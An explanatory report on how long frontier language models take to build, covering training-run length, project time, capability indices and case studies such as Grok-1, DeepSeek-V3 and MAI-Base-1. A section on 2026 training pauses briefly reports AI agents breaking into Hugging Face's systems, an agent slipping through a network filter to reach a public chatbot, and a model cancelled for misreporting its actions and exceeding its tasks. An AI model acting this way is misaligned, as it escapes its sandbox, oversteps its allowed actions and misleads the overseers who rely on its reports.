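# How long it takes to build a frontier language model: training runs, new labs, followers and what the record implies for forecasts

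## What is being timed, and what counts as the frontier?

A large language model is a computer program that learns to predict text by training on a very large amount of writing, and can then answer questions, write code or carry out work on a computer. A frontier model is about as capable as the best publicly known models on the day of its release. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have built many of them, and newer companies keep trying to catch up. Forecasters and policymakers often want to know how long the work takes. Published figures are hard to compare because some cover only the main training computation and others start from the company's founding. For xAI's Grok-1, the public record supports answers from two to eight months.

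### The stages of development

A developer first buys or rents thousands of GPUs, the processors that do the arithmetic, while its staff collect text and code and filter out material of little use. Researchers then train small models to compare designs and mixtures of data, because a poor choice wastes little computing at small scale but a great deal in the final run. xAI, which Elon Musk founded in 2023, built a prototype called Grok-0 before its first public model. According to xAI's *Announcing Grok* (2023), Grok-0 had 33 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. Its successor, Grok-1, has 314 billion.

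Pretraining comes next and is usually the longest training stage. The model repeatedly predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word), and after each batch of predictions the training program adjusts the parameters to reduce the error. *GLM-5 Scales Up* reports that the Chinese company Z.ai pretrained its model GLM-5 on 28.5 trillion tokens. The chips have to stay synchronized for weeks or months, so a single faulty part can stall all of them, and engineers spend much of this stage keeping the hardware running. The result is a base model, which can continue a text fluently but does not yet behave like an assistant.

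Post-training covers everything that turns the base model into a usable product. Developers train the model on examples of good answers and use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the training program strengthens the behavior that scored well. This stage has become more important since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering.

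Before release, the developer tests the finished model for ability and dangerous behaviour, sometimes with outside help. For example, the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis (2026) evaluated Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 before the public could use it. Release can happen in steps, first to a small group of early users and then to everyone. For some models, the developer then publishes the parameters for anyone to download.

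The stages overlap. A lab can post-train one base model while it pretrains the next, and it can release several products from the same base model. A new model name therefore does not necessarily mean a new pretraining run, so development times inferred from release dates can be wrong.

### Four durations

Run length is the calendar time from the start to the end of the final pretraining run. It includes interruptions but excludes prototypes, abandoned runs and post-training. It has the clearest endpoints of the four durations, although developers often don't publish the exact dates.

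Project time is longer, running from the start of work on a model to its release. The start is hard to date because much of the data and software may come from an earlier model, and there is no obvious rule for how much of that earlier work to count. The end can also be unclear if a company announces a model weeks before most people can use it.

For a new company, the more interesting figure is lab time, the calendar time from the lab's founding (or its restart, if an existing company rebuilds its effort) to the release of its first frontier model. Lab time includes hiring, raising money and obtaining chips. It also includes any time the lab spends releasing models that fall short of the frontier.

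Lag is the time between the first model reaching a given capability level and the first model from another specified group matching it. The group might be open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. A lag of six months does not show that the follower built its model in six months, because it may have started long before the leader's release and may already have had most of its chips and staff.

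### Two measures of the frontier

Lab time and lag both depend on a judgement that one model is as good as another. Developers and outside testers make that judgement using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with a scoring rule. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, finds that benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years, meaning that the best models all score near the top and the test no longer separates them.

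The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) gets around this by joining many benchmarks into one scale. Epoch AI used 41 of them as of June 2026. The method, which *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) sets out, relies on overlaps. Suppose one model has taken tests A and B, and a second has taken B and C. Their results on B show how the two models compare, and through them how hard A is relative to C, even though neither model took both. With hundreds of models and dozens of tests, a statistical fit can place them all on one line. For each model and benchmark the fit assumes an S-shaped curve of roughly this form:

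expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−s(C − D)))

Here C is the model's capability, D the benchmark's difficulty and s its slope. When C equals D, the expected score is 50 per cent. A benchmark with a large s goes from nearly impossible to nearly solved over a small range of capability, so it saturates quickly.

The units are arbitrary, set by fixing Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 at 150. Epoch AI scores a model only if it has at least four benchmark results. Because Epoch estimates all the scores together, new results can slightly shift those of old models. The scores are also uncertain. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, scores 126.2, with a 90 per cent interval from 120.8 to 130.1.

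A single number makes sense only if models that do well on one test tend to do well on others. They mostly do. Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73 across 17 benchmarks, though a model can still be strong in one field and ordinary in another. Developers can also tune a model to popular benchmarks. Epoch sees some evidence that makers of open-weight models do this more aggressively. If so, the index would understate how far those models trail.

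*General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* makes a more basic objection, to the scale itself. It compares the ECI to IQ, where modelling assumptions determine the size of the intervals, so a ten-point gain may not mean the same thing at different points on the scale. If this is right, it weakens claims about the speed of progress more than claims about the timing of individual models. An analyst needs only the order of the scores and the release dates to say when a second lab matched a first.

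The second measure, the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, is a weighted average of tests that Artificial Analysis runs itself under the same conditions for every model. Version 5.0.1, which the company used in late November 2026, has nine evaluations in four equally weighted categories covering knowledge work, coding, science and general knowledge. The heaviest components, at 15 per cent each, include long office projects with thousands of source files, changes to open-source software, and scientific tasks at a computer terminal. Another 15 per cent comes from 3,000 factual questions, with credit for right answers and for not making things up. The tests are mainly in English, and the company measures speech and multilingual ability separately.

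This index works well for comparing models on the same day but poorly for tracking change over time, because Artificial Analysis keeps replacing tests that have become too easy. The machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka (2026) warns that scores from different versions may reflect changes in the tests as well as in the models. For example, Claude Fable 5 scored 64.9 at its launch on 9 June 2026, 60 in mid-July, 62 on 1 September and 50 under version 4.3 later that month.

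### A moving target

The best score keeps rising while developers work. Epoch AI estimates that the top ECI score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning training. GPT-4 led the field in March 2023 with a score of 126.2, and eleven months later 126.5 was still enough for Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus to take the lead. By December 2024 OpenAI's o1 had reached 142.7, and even Phi-4, a small Microsoft model, had reached 131.0. At the recent pace, a developer planning a one-year project has to aim about 14 points above today's best model to match the leaders when the project ends.

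The cutoff for the frontier is partly a matter of choice. In July 2026, Artificial Analysis' *Four frontier launches in eight days* (2026) counted six labs with a model above 50 on its index, up from two in early June. The leading model scored 60 at the time, and a cutoff of 57 would have admitted three labs.

A change in the test can also change whether a model counts as frontier. Early in September 2026, OODA Loop's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra on Artificial Analysis benchmarks* relayed a result that put GPT-6 Astra about level with the older GPT-5.6 Sol, which was five points behind the leader on 1 September. Artificial Analysis then revised its index, and version 4.3 placed Astra in a tie for first, six points ahead of Sol. Any claim that a model reached the frontier therefore needs a date, a measure and, for this index, a version number.

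### Grok-1 and the choice of clock

xAI announced Grok-1 on 3 November 2023, and described it as the best it could do with two months of training. The same announcement gave four months as the development time. Musk had founded the company in March 2023 and presented it to the public in July.

| What the clock covers | Start | End | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training, by xAI's account | No exact date available | Pretraining ended in October 2023 | Two months |
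| Development, by xAI's account | About July 2023 | 3 November 2023 | Four months |
| Company founding to model announcement | March 2023 | 3 November 2023 | About eight months |

The two-month figure is the closest to a run length, but it may not be one. xAI's *Open Release of Grok-1* places the end of pretraining in October 2023 and gives no starting date. The run began around August if all two months went on pretraining, but it was shorter if they included some post-training. The Vector Institute's *xAI just released a 314B MoE model called Grok-1. So what?* noted that xAI had released no details of its data or hardware, so outsiders can't work out the duration from the computation involved either.

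Grok-1's project time was probably longer than four months. xAI tested the model on a Hungarian school mathematics exam from the end of May 2023 and wrote that it had collected its dataset before the exam appeared. If so, some of the data work was done before June, and the project took at least five months. The news site Data Phoenix reported that the training data extended into the third quarter of 2023. Both statements can be true if xAI added newer material later, but the company did not explain the difference.

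Secondary accounts also create confusion about the founding date. Contrary Research gives it as July 2023, the month of the public announcement. Maginative's *Elon Musk's xAI Open-Sources Grok-1* says xAI trained the model within three months of its founding, which fits the interval from July to October. Counting from March instead makes the interval more than twice as long.

None of these intervals is a completed lab time, because Grok-1 did not reach the frontier. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many academic subjects, xAI reported 73.0 per cent for Grok-1, 70.0 for OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and 86.4 for GPT-4, which had by then been public for more than seven months. Grok-1 came closer to GPT-4 on HumanEval, a test of short programming tasks, with 63.2 per cent against 67. On MATH, a set of school competition problems, it scored 23.9 per cent, compared with 23.5 for GPT-3.5 and 42.5 for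 GPT-4.

The Hungarian exam is useful here because its questions were too new to be in the dataset xAI described. xAI's staff marked the answers by hand and gave 59 per cent to Grok-1, 41 to GPT-3.5 and 68 to GPT-4. One exam is weak evidence, but the benchmarks also put Grok-1 between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Epoch's table has no ECI score for Grok-1, but it lists the June 2023 version of GPT-3.5 at 113.0, about 13 points below the original GPT-4. That gap is about two years of progress at the pace of models without reasoning training.

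This was fast work for a company eight months old, but by xAI's own figures the model fell short of the frontier. The company's lab time was therefore still running in November 2023 and could end only with a later model.

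## How long does the training run itself last?

Some developers publish more about their training runs than xAI did for Grok-1. When the size of the model, the amount of text and the number of chips are all public, anyone can estimate the run length with a single division:

run length = training compute / (number of chips × peak speed × utilisation)

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train the model. Peak speed is the largest number of operations a chip can do per second, according to its maker. Utilisation is the share of that speed that the run achieves. It is well below 100 per cent because chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or from one another.

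A rule of thumb gives the compute:

training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

As a token passes through the model, each active parameter takes part in two operations, one multiplication and one addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about four more. Many large models are now mixtures of experts, which contain many alternative blocks of parameters, called experts, and send each token through only a few of them, so only some of the parameters are active for any given token.

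### DeepSeek-V3

The Chinese company DeepSeek released DeepSeek-V3 in December 2024. In the company's own tests, it was comparable to GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, two leading closed models of the time. The model has 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active for any one token, and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens (DeepSeek, 2024). The training compute was therefore about 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion, or 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. Using the total parameter count instead would make the compute estimate 18 times too high and imply a run of more than two years.

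DeepSeek trained the model on 2,048 H800s, a version of the H100 chip with slower links between processors. A later paper from the company, *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025), reports a measured speed of 385 trillion operations per second on each chip. That is 38.9 per cent of a peak of about 989 trillion. The formula then gives:

3.3 × 10^24 / (2,048 × 3.85 × 10^14) ≈ 4.2 million seconds ≈ 48 days

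DeepSeek counts 2.664 million GPU-hours for pretraining, which on 2,048 chips comes to 1,301 hours, or 54 days. The measured throughput of 272.8 billion tokens a day gives the same answer. The formula's estimate is about 11 per cent too short, probably in large part because the rule of thumb ignores attention, the operation in which the model compares tokens with one another. The measured speed includes that work.

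Pretraining alone took about 54 days. The figure of 57 days that people sometimes give is based on the total of 2.788 million GPU-hours, which also includes 119,000 GPU-hours spent teaching the model to handle longer texts and 5,000 GPU-hours of post-training.

Even the 54-day figure is converted from GPU-hours, assuming that every chip worked throughout the run. That assumption seems safe for DeepSeek-V3, because the company writes that pretraining took less than two months and that it never had to go back to an earlier saved version. For other models, the estimate can be far off. *EngGPT2* (2026) describes a much smaller model whose developers had up to 512 chips. One later stage of its training used about 12,000 GPU-hours, which would have taken a day on all 512 chips, but it took seven days because the developers used only 64.

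Utilisation figures from different developers are comparable only if they are calculated the same way. DeepSeek-V3's training run has a utilisation of 38.9 or 43.7 per cent, depending on how much of the attention arithmetic is counted. DeepSeek also did much of the training in a faster, less precise number format but measured utilisation against the chip's peak speed in a slower one.

### MAI-Base-1

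Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* describes a reasoning model built on MAI-Base-1, a more recent base model trained on newer chips. MAI-Base-1 has 962 billion parameters, of which 34.7 billion are active, and its main pretraining phase covered 30 trillion tokens on 8,192 GB200 chips. Microsoft AI takes a GB200's peak speed to be 2.5 × 10^15 operations per second and puts utilisation at about 20 per cent.

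The compute comes to 6.2 × 10^24 FLOP, for which the formula gives a duration of about 1.5 million seconds, or just under 18 days. This excludes interruptions, which Microsoft AI tracks using goodput, the ideal duration of a run divided by its actual duration. The MAI-Base-1 run achieved 90.0 per cent goodput, with 51 hours of overhead. If that overhead was a tenth of the total, the run lasted about 510 hours, or 21 days.

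| | DeepSeek-V3 | MAI-Base-1 |
|---|---|---|
| Active parameters | 37 billion | 34.7 billion |
| Pretraining tokens | 14.8 trillion | 30 trillion |
| Training compute, by the rule of thumb | 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP | 6.2 × 10^24 FLOP |
| Chips | 2,048 H800 | 8,192 GB200 |
| Utilisation | 38.9% | About 20% |
| Run length from the formula | 48 days | 18 days |
| Run length from the developer's records | 54 days | About 21 days |

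The largest part of the overhead, 18 hours, came from running below normal speed. The run made no progress for another 14 hours, and it spent 6.5 hours repeating work lost when the system restarted from a saved copy. After the main phase, Microsoft AI trained the model on a further 3.55 trillion tokens with more science, mathematics and code, which would add a little over two days at the same speed.

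MAI-Base-1 needed nearly twice the compute of DeepSeek-V3 but trained in about 40 per cent of the time. Microsoft used four times as many chips, each with about two and a half times the peak speed, though it got only about half of DeepSeek's utilisation.

Microsoft AI accepted part of that lower utilisation deliberately. It turned off some faster ways of combining results between chips so that two runs with the same settings would produce the same model down to the last bit, which makes faults easier to find. The design of the model also affects utilisation. When the team moved from 192 experts to 512 and doubled the number of chips, utilisation fell from 22 per cent to about 16, and new software brought it back to 20. At 16 per cent, the final run would have lasted about five days longer.

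This is also why a count of operations can be a poor guide to time. Microsoft AI tested a design with experts in every layer of the network instead of every other layer. One version needed slightly fewer operations than the chosen design to reach the same quality, but took roughly a fifth longer because the hardware ran it less efficiently.

Newer equipment would shorten DeepSeek-V3's pretraining run considerably. In July 2026 the chipmaker NVIDIA reported 1,648 trillion operations per second per chip for this task on its GB300 system, about four times the speed DeepSeek got from its H800s. At that speed, 2,048 chips would finish the 14.8 trillion tokens in about two weeks. The figure comes from a vendor's benchmark on 256 chips, so it leaves out the breakdowns of a real run. Speed per chip fell by only 1.5 per cent when NVIDIA used 1,024 chips. Software accounts for some of the gain, since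 the same GB300 system became 1.5 times faster at this task in six months.

The length of a training run is a poor indicator of how much compute it used. Pretraining EngGPT2 took about 23 days, slightly longer than pretraining MAI-Base-1, but used less than a hundredth of the compute. Developers choose the number of chips and the size of the model together, and both large and small runs tend to take weeks or months.

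### The trend since 2020

Epoch AI estimates that the training time of frontier language models has grown about 1.4-fold a year since 2020, with a 90 per cent interval of 1.3 to 1.5. At that rate, it doubles about every two years. The estimate comes from a straight-line fit of the logarithm of training time against publication date.

"Frontier" here refers to training compute rather than capability. Epoch AI counted a model if it was among the five largest by training compute when it came out and there was enough information to estimate how long it trained. That left 38 models. The sample excludes developers that publish nothing about their runs, and those runs could be longer or shorter.

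DeepSeek-V3 and MAI-Base-1 are both small by this standard, so they are weak evidence of whether the trend has continued. The largest known run in Epoch AI's records is xAI's Grok 4, at roughly 5 × 10^26 FLOP. That is about 80 times the compute of MAI-Base-1, and Microsoft's 8,192 chips would have needed almost four years to complete it at the same utilisation. Developers of the largest models have had to add chips very quickly to keep their runs under a year.

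### Why a lab would not train for years

A lab can get more compute by running its chips for longer, but *The longest training run* (Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2022) explains why this eventually stops being worthwhile. Chips and training methods keep improving, so a lab that starts a very long run today will lose to one that starts later with better chips and methods and finishes on the same day.

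Suppose a lab has a fixed budget and a fixed deadline. It buys its chips on the day the run starts and keeps them until the end. The computing speed that a dollar buys grows at a continuous rate g, so a start L years before the deadline means chips that are worse by a factor of e^(−gL) than those on sale at the deadline. The total compute is speed multiplied by time:

compute ∝ L × e^(−gL)

For short runs, starting earlier helps, because the extra time outweighs the slightly worse chips. For very long runs it hurts. The slope of the curve is e^(−gL) × (1 − gL), which reaches zero when gL = 1. The best length is therefore

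L = 1/g

Sevilla and colleagues assumed that hardware price-performance doubles every 2.46 years, a growth rate of g = 0.281 per year. If hardware progress were the only factor, the longest worthwhile training run would be about 3.55 years, or 43 months.

Better training methods shorten this a great deal. Waiting for a method that halves the compute needed for a given result helps as much as waiting for chips that are twice as good, so the two growth rates add. Epoch AI's later estimates are 1.35-fold a year for hardware and 3-fold a year for algorithms. The natural logarithms of these numbers are 0.30 and 1.10, so g = 1.40 and L = 0.71 years, or 8.6 months. The 90 per cent interval is 6.1 to 14.2 months. Most of that width probably comes from uncertainty about algorithmic progress, which Epoch AI estimates at between 2-fold and 6-fold a year.

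Rising budgets give a lab another reason to wait to start training, since it may have more money to spend next year. Whether this shortens the run depends on whether the lab can add chips after training starts.

| What improves while the lab waits | Longest sensible run |
|---|---|
| Hardware | 3.6 years |
| Hardware and methods | 1.2 years |
| Hardware and budget, no chips added later | 9.1 months |
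| Hardware, methods and budget, no chips added later | 6.5 months |
| Hardware, methods and budget, chips added during the run | 10.2 months |
| Hardware and methods, with Epoch AI's later growth rates | 8.6 months |

All rows except the last use the growth rates from 2022. The rate for algorithmic progress, 0.54 a year, came from research on image recognition and is about half the newer figure. Sevilla and colleagues called it the biggest uncertainty in their model and suspected it was too low.

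Epoch AI left budgets out of its 8.6-month figure because it believes that, with some engineering effort, a lab can add new chips mid-run. If so, the lab doesn't need to wait for the money before starting. When hardware progress is the only factor, the argument holds exactly and the budget drops out of the equation.

Buying more chips during the run works less well if training methods are also improving. In May 2026, Sevilla and colleagues added a case in which the lab fixes its training method at the start. Chips bought later then run an ageing method, which gives the lab a reason to start later after all. With the 2022 rates, this lowers the limit from 1.2 years to 10.2 months. The same equation gives between six and seven months with Epoch AI's newer rates for hardware and algorithms and the 2022 rate of budget growth. The 8.6-month figure may therefore be a little high, although six to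 seven months is still inside Epoch AI's interval.

### Do labs choose run lengths this way?

In practice, a cluster does other work before and after a training run, whereas the model describes a lab that buys chips for one run and gets no further use from them. A short run therefore wastes very little, while a long one delays the release, which can lose the lab customers and attention. Sevilla and colleagues accept part of this objection, writing that a lab renting a small share of a cloud provider's chips should wait as long as possible and then train briefly on a very large number of them.

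The known runs fit this objection better than they fit the model. If DeepSeek and Microsoft had each bought chips for a single run under the assumptions behind the 8.6-month figure, DeepSeek's 54-day run would have achieved only about 46 per cent of the effective compute available from a run of the best length, and Microsoft's 21-day run about 20 per cent. It is much more likely that both companies had other uses for their chips than that either made such a large mistake.

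Adding chips can shorten a run only so far, because the updates to the model have to happen one after another. Microsoft AI used about 134 million tokens for each update, so pretraining on 30 trillion tokens took roughly 220,000 updates, at about seven seconds each. More chips make each update faster only until communication between them takes up the time saved.

The objection also concerns hardware. New chips arrive every year or two, so waiting three months often brings nothing better. Labs also keep using old chips. Epoch AI measured how long each chip design stayed in use for training frontier models, defined here as the ten largest by compute. For the five recent designs that had gone out of use, the median time from the chip's release to the publication of the last frontier model trained on it was 3.9 years, with a range of 2.3 to 4.5. If every lab bought the most cost-effective chips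 just before each run, old designs should disappear sooner than this.

This is good evidence that the model doesn't describe how labs decide, but it is weaker evidence against the limit itself. The 3.9-year figure is based on the last use of a chip, which may come long after most labs have moved on, and it includes the delay between the end of training and publication. More importantly, hardware contributes only 0.30 of the total rate of 1.40. If hardware progress gave labs no reason to wait, the limit would rise from 8.6 months to about 11.

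The limit on a run's length depends much more on whether a lab can adopt better methods during the run. Readers of *The longest training run* on the forum LessWrong pointed out that developers regularly save copies of a partly trained model and can resume from one, even with an improved learning method. If a lab could add every new method to a run already under way, only hardware progress would limit the run's length, and that limit would be more than three years.

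Some improvements can probably enter this way, such as faster software or better data for the later part of the run. Changes to the architecture are harder, because the saved parameters belong to the old design. Microsoft AI worked through five generations of its model before the final run. It estimated that the version 2 design would have needed about 1.7 times as much training to match the final one. The team made no manual changes to the configuration once the main run had started. This is only one case, but it supports the assumption that a lab commits to most of its method on the first day.

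Breakdowns used to be another reason for short runs. Sevilla and colleagues cite the logbook for Meta's OPT model, where engineers could not keep training going for more than one or two days at a time on 128 machines. The MAI-Base-1 run lost only about two days in three weeks on a much larger system, so breakdowns are now a weaker constraint.

The limit is also soft. Under the same assumptions, a run of half the best length still gets 82 per cent of the maximum effective compute, and a run of twice the best length gets 74 per cent. A lab with a good reason to train for a year could therefore do so without losing much. The argument implies that a run of several years is very unlikely while methods improve at anything like the present rate, but forecasters cannot use it to predict whether the next run will take three months or ten.

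### When the trend would reach the limit

Epoch AI expects run length to reach 8.6 months in about May 2027 if it keeps growing 1.4-fold a year. The 90 per cent interval runs from August 2025, which has already passed, to September 2029. Epoch AI's earlier version of the analysis, *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits*, assumed a cap of one year instead of 8.6 months and estimated that runs would reach it in March 2029, with an interval from February 2028 to November 2030. The higher cap explains only about a year of the difference, because run length would take almost exactly a year to grow from 8.6 to 12 months at the same rate.

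Counting back from the May 2027 date, the trend implies runs of a little under four months in December 2024 and about seven and a half months in December 2026. Published start and end dates for one of the largest current runs would help test this trend. If those runs still take three or four months, run length has probably stopped growing well before the theoretical limit, and the roughly fivefold yearly growth in frontier training compute now has to come almost entirely from more and faster chips.

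## How much time passes before and after the final run?

Much of the work on a model happens before or after its final run. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4.5's final run lasted 90 to 165 days, probably from May to September 2024. OpenAI released the model about five months later, in February 2025, so the run took up only about half the time between its start and the release. OpenAI had also been preparing for the run before May.

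### Work before the run

Hugging Face, which runs a platform for sharing AI models, published an unusually frank account of this preparation in *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025). The playbook covers the making of SmolLM3, a model with 3 billion parameters trained on 11 trillion tokens. SmolLM3 is far too small to be a frontier model, but larger projects go through similar steps.

The team starts with a design known to work and tests one change at a time in small training runs called ablations. If a change helps, the team adds it to the design and tests the next change against the new version, so much of this work has to happen in order. A lab with more chips can run many tests at once, but two changes that help separately may not help together, because the changes interact.

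Researchers run these tests because their intuitions are unreliable. For example, training on a large collection of scientific papers can make small models worse because the papers are specialised and written in a narrow style, though one might expect them to be excellent training data.

Small tests can also mislead. Hugging Face found that some results did not hold at full scale, and it restarted SmolLM3's training after 1 trillion tokens, about a tenth of the way through. Time lost this way counts towards project time but not run length.

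Preparation takes much longer when a team has to build everything itself. For BLOOM, an open counterpart to GPT-3, dozens of contributors worked for a year on the training software, the text collection and the tokenizer, which cuts text into tokens. Hugging Face now thinks that two or three people could pretrain a model like Meta's Llama 3, and it advises small teams to build a new model every two or three months. That advice assumes that good tools and designs are already available, and it is little help in estimating how long a frontier lab needs to find unpublished improvements.

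### What the experiments cost

Few labs publish the dates of their experiments, but some spending figures are available. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) estimated how much of three companies' R&D computing budget went on the final runs of released models. Their estimate includes post-training in the final run.

| Company | Period of spending | R&D compute spending | Share spent on final runs |
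|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |

The rest paid for experiments, artificially generated training data, basic research, and models that the companies never released. MiniMax's higher share depends heavily on Hailuo 02, a video model. Without the Hailuo models, the share falls to 12.2 per cent. That figure is probably too low, because the total still includes the cost of Hailuo's experiments.

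The totals for Z.ai and MiniMax come from the companies' share-listing documents. OpenAI's total is less certain. Press reports put its 2024 spending at $3 billion for training compute, plus $1 billion for research compute whose cost OpenAI was spreading over several years. Epoch AI assumed this meant two years and counted $2 billion. The assumption makes little difference, because counting only $1 billion would raise the share for final runs from 9.6 per cent to 12 per cent.

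These are shares of spending, and a project's time may divide differently. At $2 per chip-hour, $5 billion would rent about 285,000 H100 chips for a year. GPT-4.5's run used between 40,000 and 100,000, so most of OpenAI's computing capacity was probably free for other work during the run. Some of that work would have been for later models. If a lab spends 90 per cent of its money outside final runs, the final run could therefore still take up half of a project's calendar time.

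*Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, from Rethink Priorities, estimates that GPT-3's final run accounted for about a quarter of the project's total compute cost, including trial and error. This share is larger than in the company-wide figures, partly because those include research that belongs to no particular model.

### From the end of training to release

After the final run, a developer still has to finish post-training and test the model, and sometimes it also chooses to wait. Rethink Priorities estimates that GPT-3's publication was delayed by four months and that of Gopher, a larger model from DeepMind, by nine. Both delays are counted from the day the paper could have been ready if the developer had worked on it as fast as possible, which is itself an estimate. Each developer seems to have waited partly to keep a powerful model from spreading.

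A paper's publication date can be misleading about when its model was finished. DeepMind had Gopher by December 2020 but did not publish the paper until December 2021. If nine of those twelve months were deliberate delay, evaluating the model and writing the paper took only about three.

Competition has since given labs more reason to avoid a nine-month wait, but safety requirements have become stricter. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) divides a model's life into research, use by the company's own staff, and use by customers, and requires a safety review before each move to the next stage. OpenAI acknowledges that the reviews slow its releases but has not published how long they take.

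Some safety work also slows training. OpenAI said its new monitoring uses roughly 20 per cent as much computing as running the monitored models, Liu (2026) reported in the Chinese business outlet Yicai. With a fixed number of chips, the extra computing makes training take longer.

### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI interrupted its training twice in the summer and autumn of 2026. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, a statement it published in August, gives two reasons for a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the latest models meant for release. AI agents that OpenAI was testing had broken into Hugging Face's systems in July, and the company had early evidence that an upcoming model, Astra, might reach the highest level of cyberattack ability in its safety rules.

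For some models the delay was longer. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported on 18 August that the largest planned reinforcement learning runs were still on hold, while smaller runs and work on products continued. According to Liu, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said a new model was still coming soon and the hold would affect later releases. GPT-6 Astra came out in early September.

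The second interruption began with an incident on 20 September. An agent in a training run was supposed to search a stored copy of the web, but it found a gap in the network filter and reached a public chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run and later paused all other training and evaluation of its most capable models. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* reported that the company also decided not to resume training the model involved. Training of the other models restarted on 1 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), so their pause lasted at most eleven days.

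Neither interruption is easy to see in OpenAI's release dates. The company released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna in the week after the September incident. At the end of September it cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October (Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*). The model was worse than GPT-6 Astra at telling users honestly what it had done, and it went beyond its assigned tasks without asking. Just after the cancellation, OpenAI launched GPT-6.1 Sol, a cheaper model (Digital Trends, *OpenAI’s new GPT-6.1 Sol gets surprisingly close to Astra*).

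A two-week pause is short in a project that lasts most of a year. The abandoned run and the cancelled release probably wasted more time, but neither will appear in a list of released models, so project times calculated from such a list leave out the projects that went worst. Outsiders also can't easily check why a project was delayed. Liu reports that some commentators suspect labs could cite safety as the reason for a delay when a training run had simply gone badly.

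### Why frequent releases do not mean short projects

*The Release Clock* (Segreto, 2026) collected the dates of 67 flagship releases from seven labs between March 2023 and July 2026 and measured the average gap between them.

| | 2024 | 2025 | 2026, to mid-July |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 103 days | 52 days | 35 days |
| Anthropic | 116 days | 55 days | 29 days |
| All seven labs together | 29 days | 14 days | 8 days |

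The bottom row is the least useful for judging development speed. Seven labs that each release a model every two months will together release one about every nine days, so the combined gap shrinks whenever another lab starts releasing models. The rows for OpenAI and Anthropic avoid this problem. In both, the gap roughly halved from 2024 to 2025 and then fell by another third or more.

Even for a single lab, though, the gap between releases is not the project time. The two are related by the number of projects under way:

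average project time = average gap between releases × average number of projects in progress

A gap of 35 days between OpenAI's releases is equally consistent with projects that took 300 days each, if eight or nine were in progress at once, and projects that took 70 days each, if two were.

Some of the change also comes from what labs choose to release. Segreto points out that they used to save improvements for a yearly flagship and now release smaller updates along the way. A lab can make that switch only once, so the gaps may not keep halving.

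Many of these updates share a base model. Epoch AI presumes that OpenAI built its first reasoning models, including o1, on GPT-4o and its smaller version. It estimates that the extra training took between 1 and 30 per cent of the compute used to train the base models. If that is right, OpenAI reached o1's level of capability without pretraining a new base model. A developer may also be able to reuse the base model of a cancelled model. OpenAI hopes to use GPT-6.1 Astra's base model for further reinforcement learning and later GPT-6 versions, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* on the blog thezvi.

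### Dating base models by what they know

Labs rarely publish which of their models share a base, but outsiders can look for clues in the models' answers about recent events. Models learn about these events mainly from pretraining data, so their answers should be less accurate for events after about the date when that data ends.

In 2026 a blogger tried to estimate where models' training data stops, using a quiz based on Wikipedia's lists of events. For each day, a model had to choose what had happened from eight options. Random guessing would get 12.5 per cent right, so the estimate is the date at which a model's results fall towards that level.

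For Anthropic's models from Claude Opus 4.7 onwards, the results pointed to a single date in late December 2025, so the blogger inferred that they all came from one pretraining run that ended around then. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models had a later cutoff than GPT-5.5, which suggested that they came from a separate base model finished around late February 2026. Asking the models for today's date gave broadly similar results.

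The blogger called all of this an estimate, with little public information to check it against. Some results were odd. Opus 5 has an official cutoff of May 2026 but seemed to have no more knowledge than the models with earlier cutoffs. One of the GPT-5.6 models appeared to have knowledge of the future, but only because its error rate was high on every date.

The Claude models plausibly share a base, but this is uncertain because two separate runs on the same collection of text would also have the same cutoff date. The end of the run is even harder to date. Claude Fable 5 launched on 9 June 2026, so if its base model was finished in late December, more than five months passed between pretraining and release. But a lab may collect its data before the run starts. If Anthropic stopped collecting in December and then trained for three months, the gap was only a little over two months. The test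 is more useful for grouping models into families than for timing the stages of a project.

### OpenAI's perplexity figures

In November 2026 OpenAI released *Perplexity and Intelligence*, which reports how well its base models, going back to GPT-3.5, predict text that they did not see in training. These results show when pretraining improved, separately from everything OpenAI did to the models afterwards.

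Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the measure with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The tester gives the model the first three words and looks up the probability it assigned to "chocolate". If that was 0.5, the penalty is −ln 0.5, or 0.69. If it was 0.1, the penalty is 2.30. Log-perplexity is the average penalty over all N tokens in the test text:

log-perplexity = −(1/N) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N)

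Here p₁ is the probability the model gave to the first correct token, and so on. Perplexity is e raised to this number, and lower is better for both.

GPT-3.5 had a log-perplexity of about 0.99, GPT-4 about 0.91, and a more recent model, which began to solve open mathematical problems, about 0.76. These scores mean that the models gave the correct next token a geometric mean probability of about 37, 40 and 47 per cent respectively.

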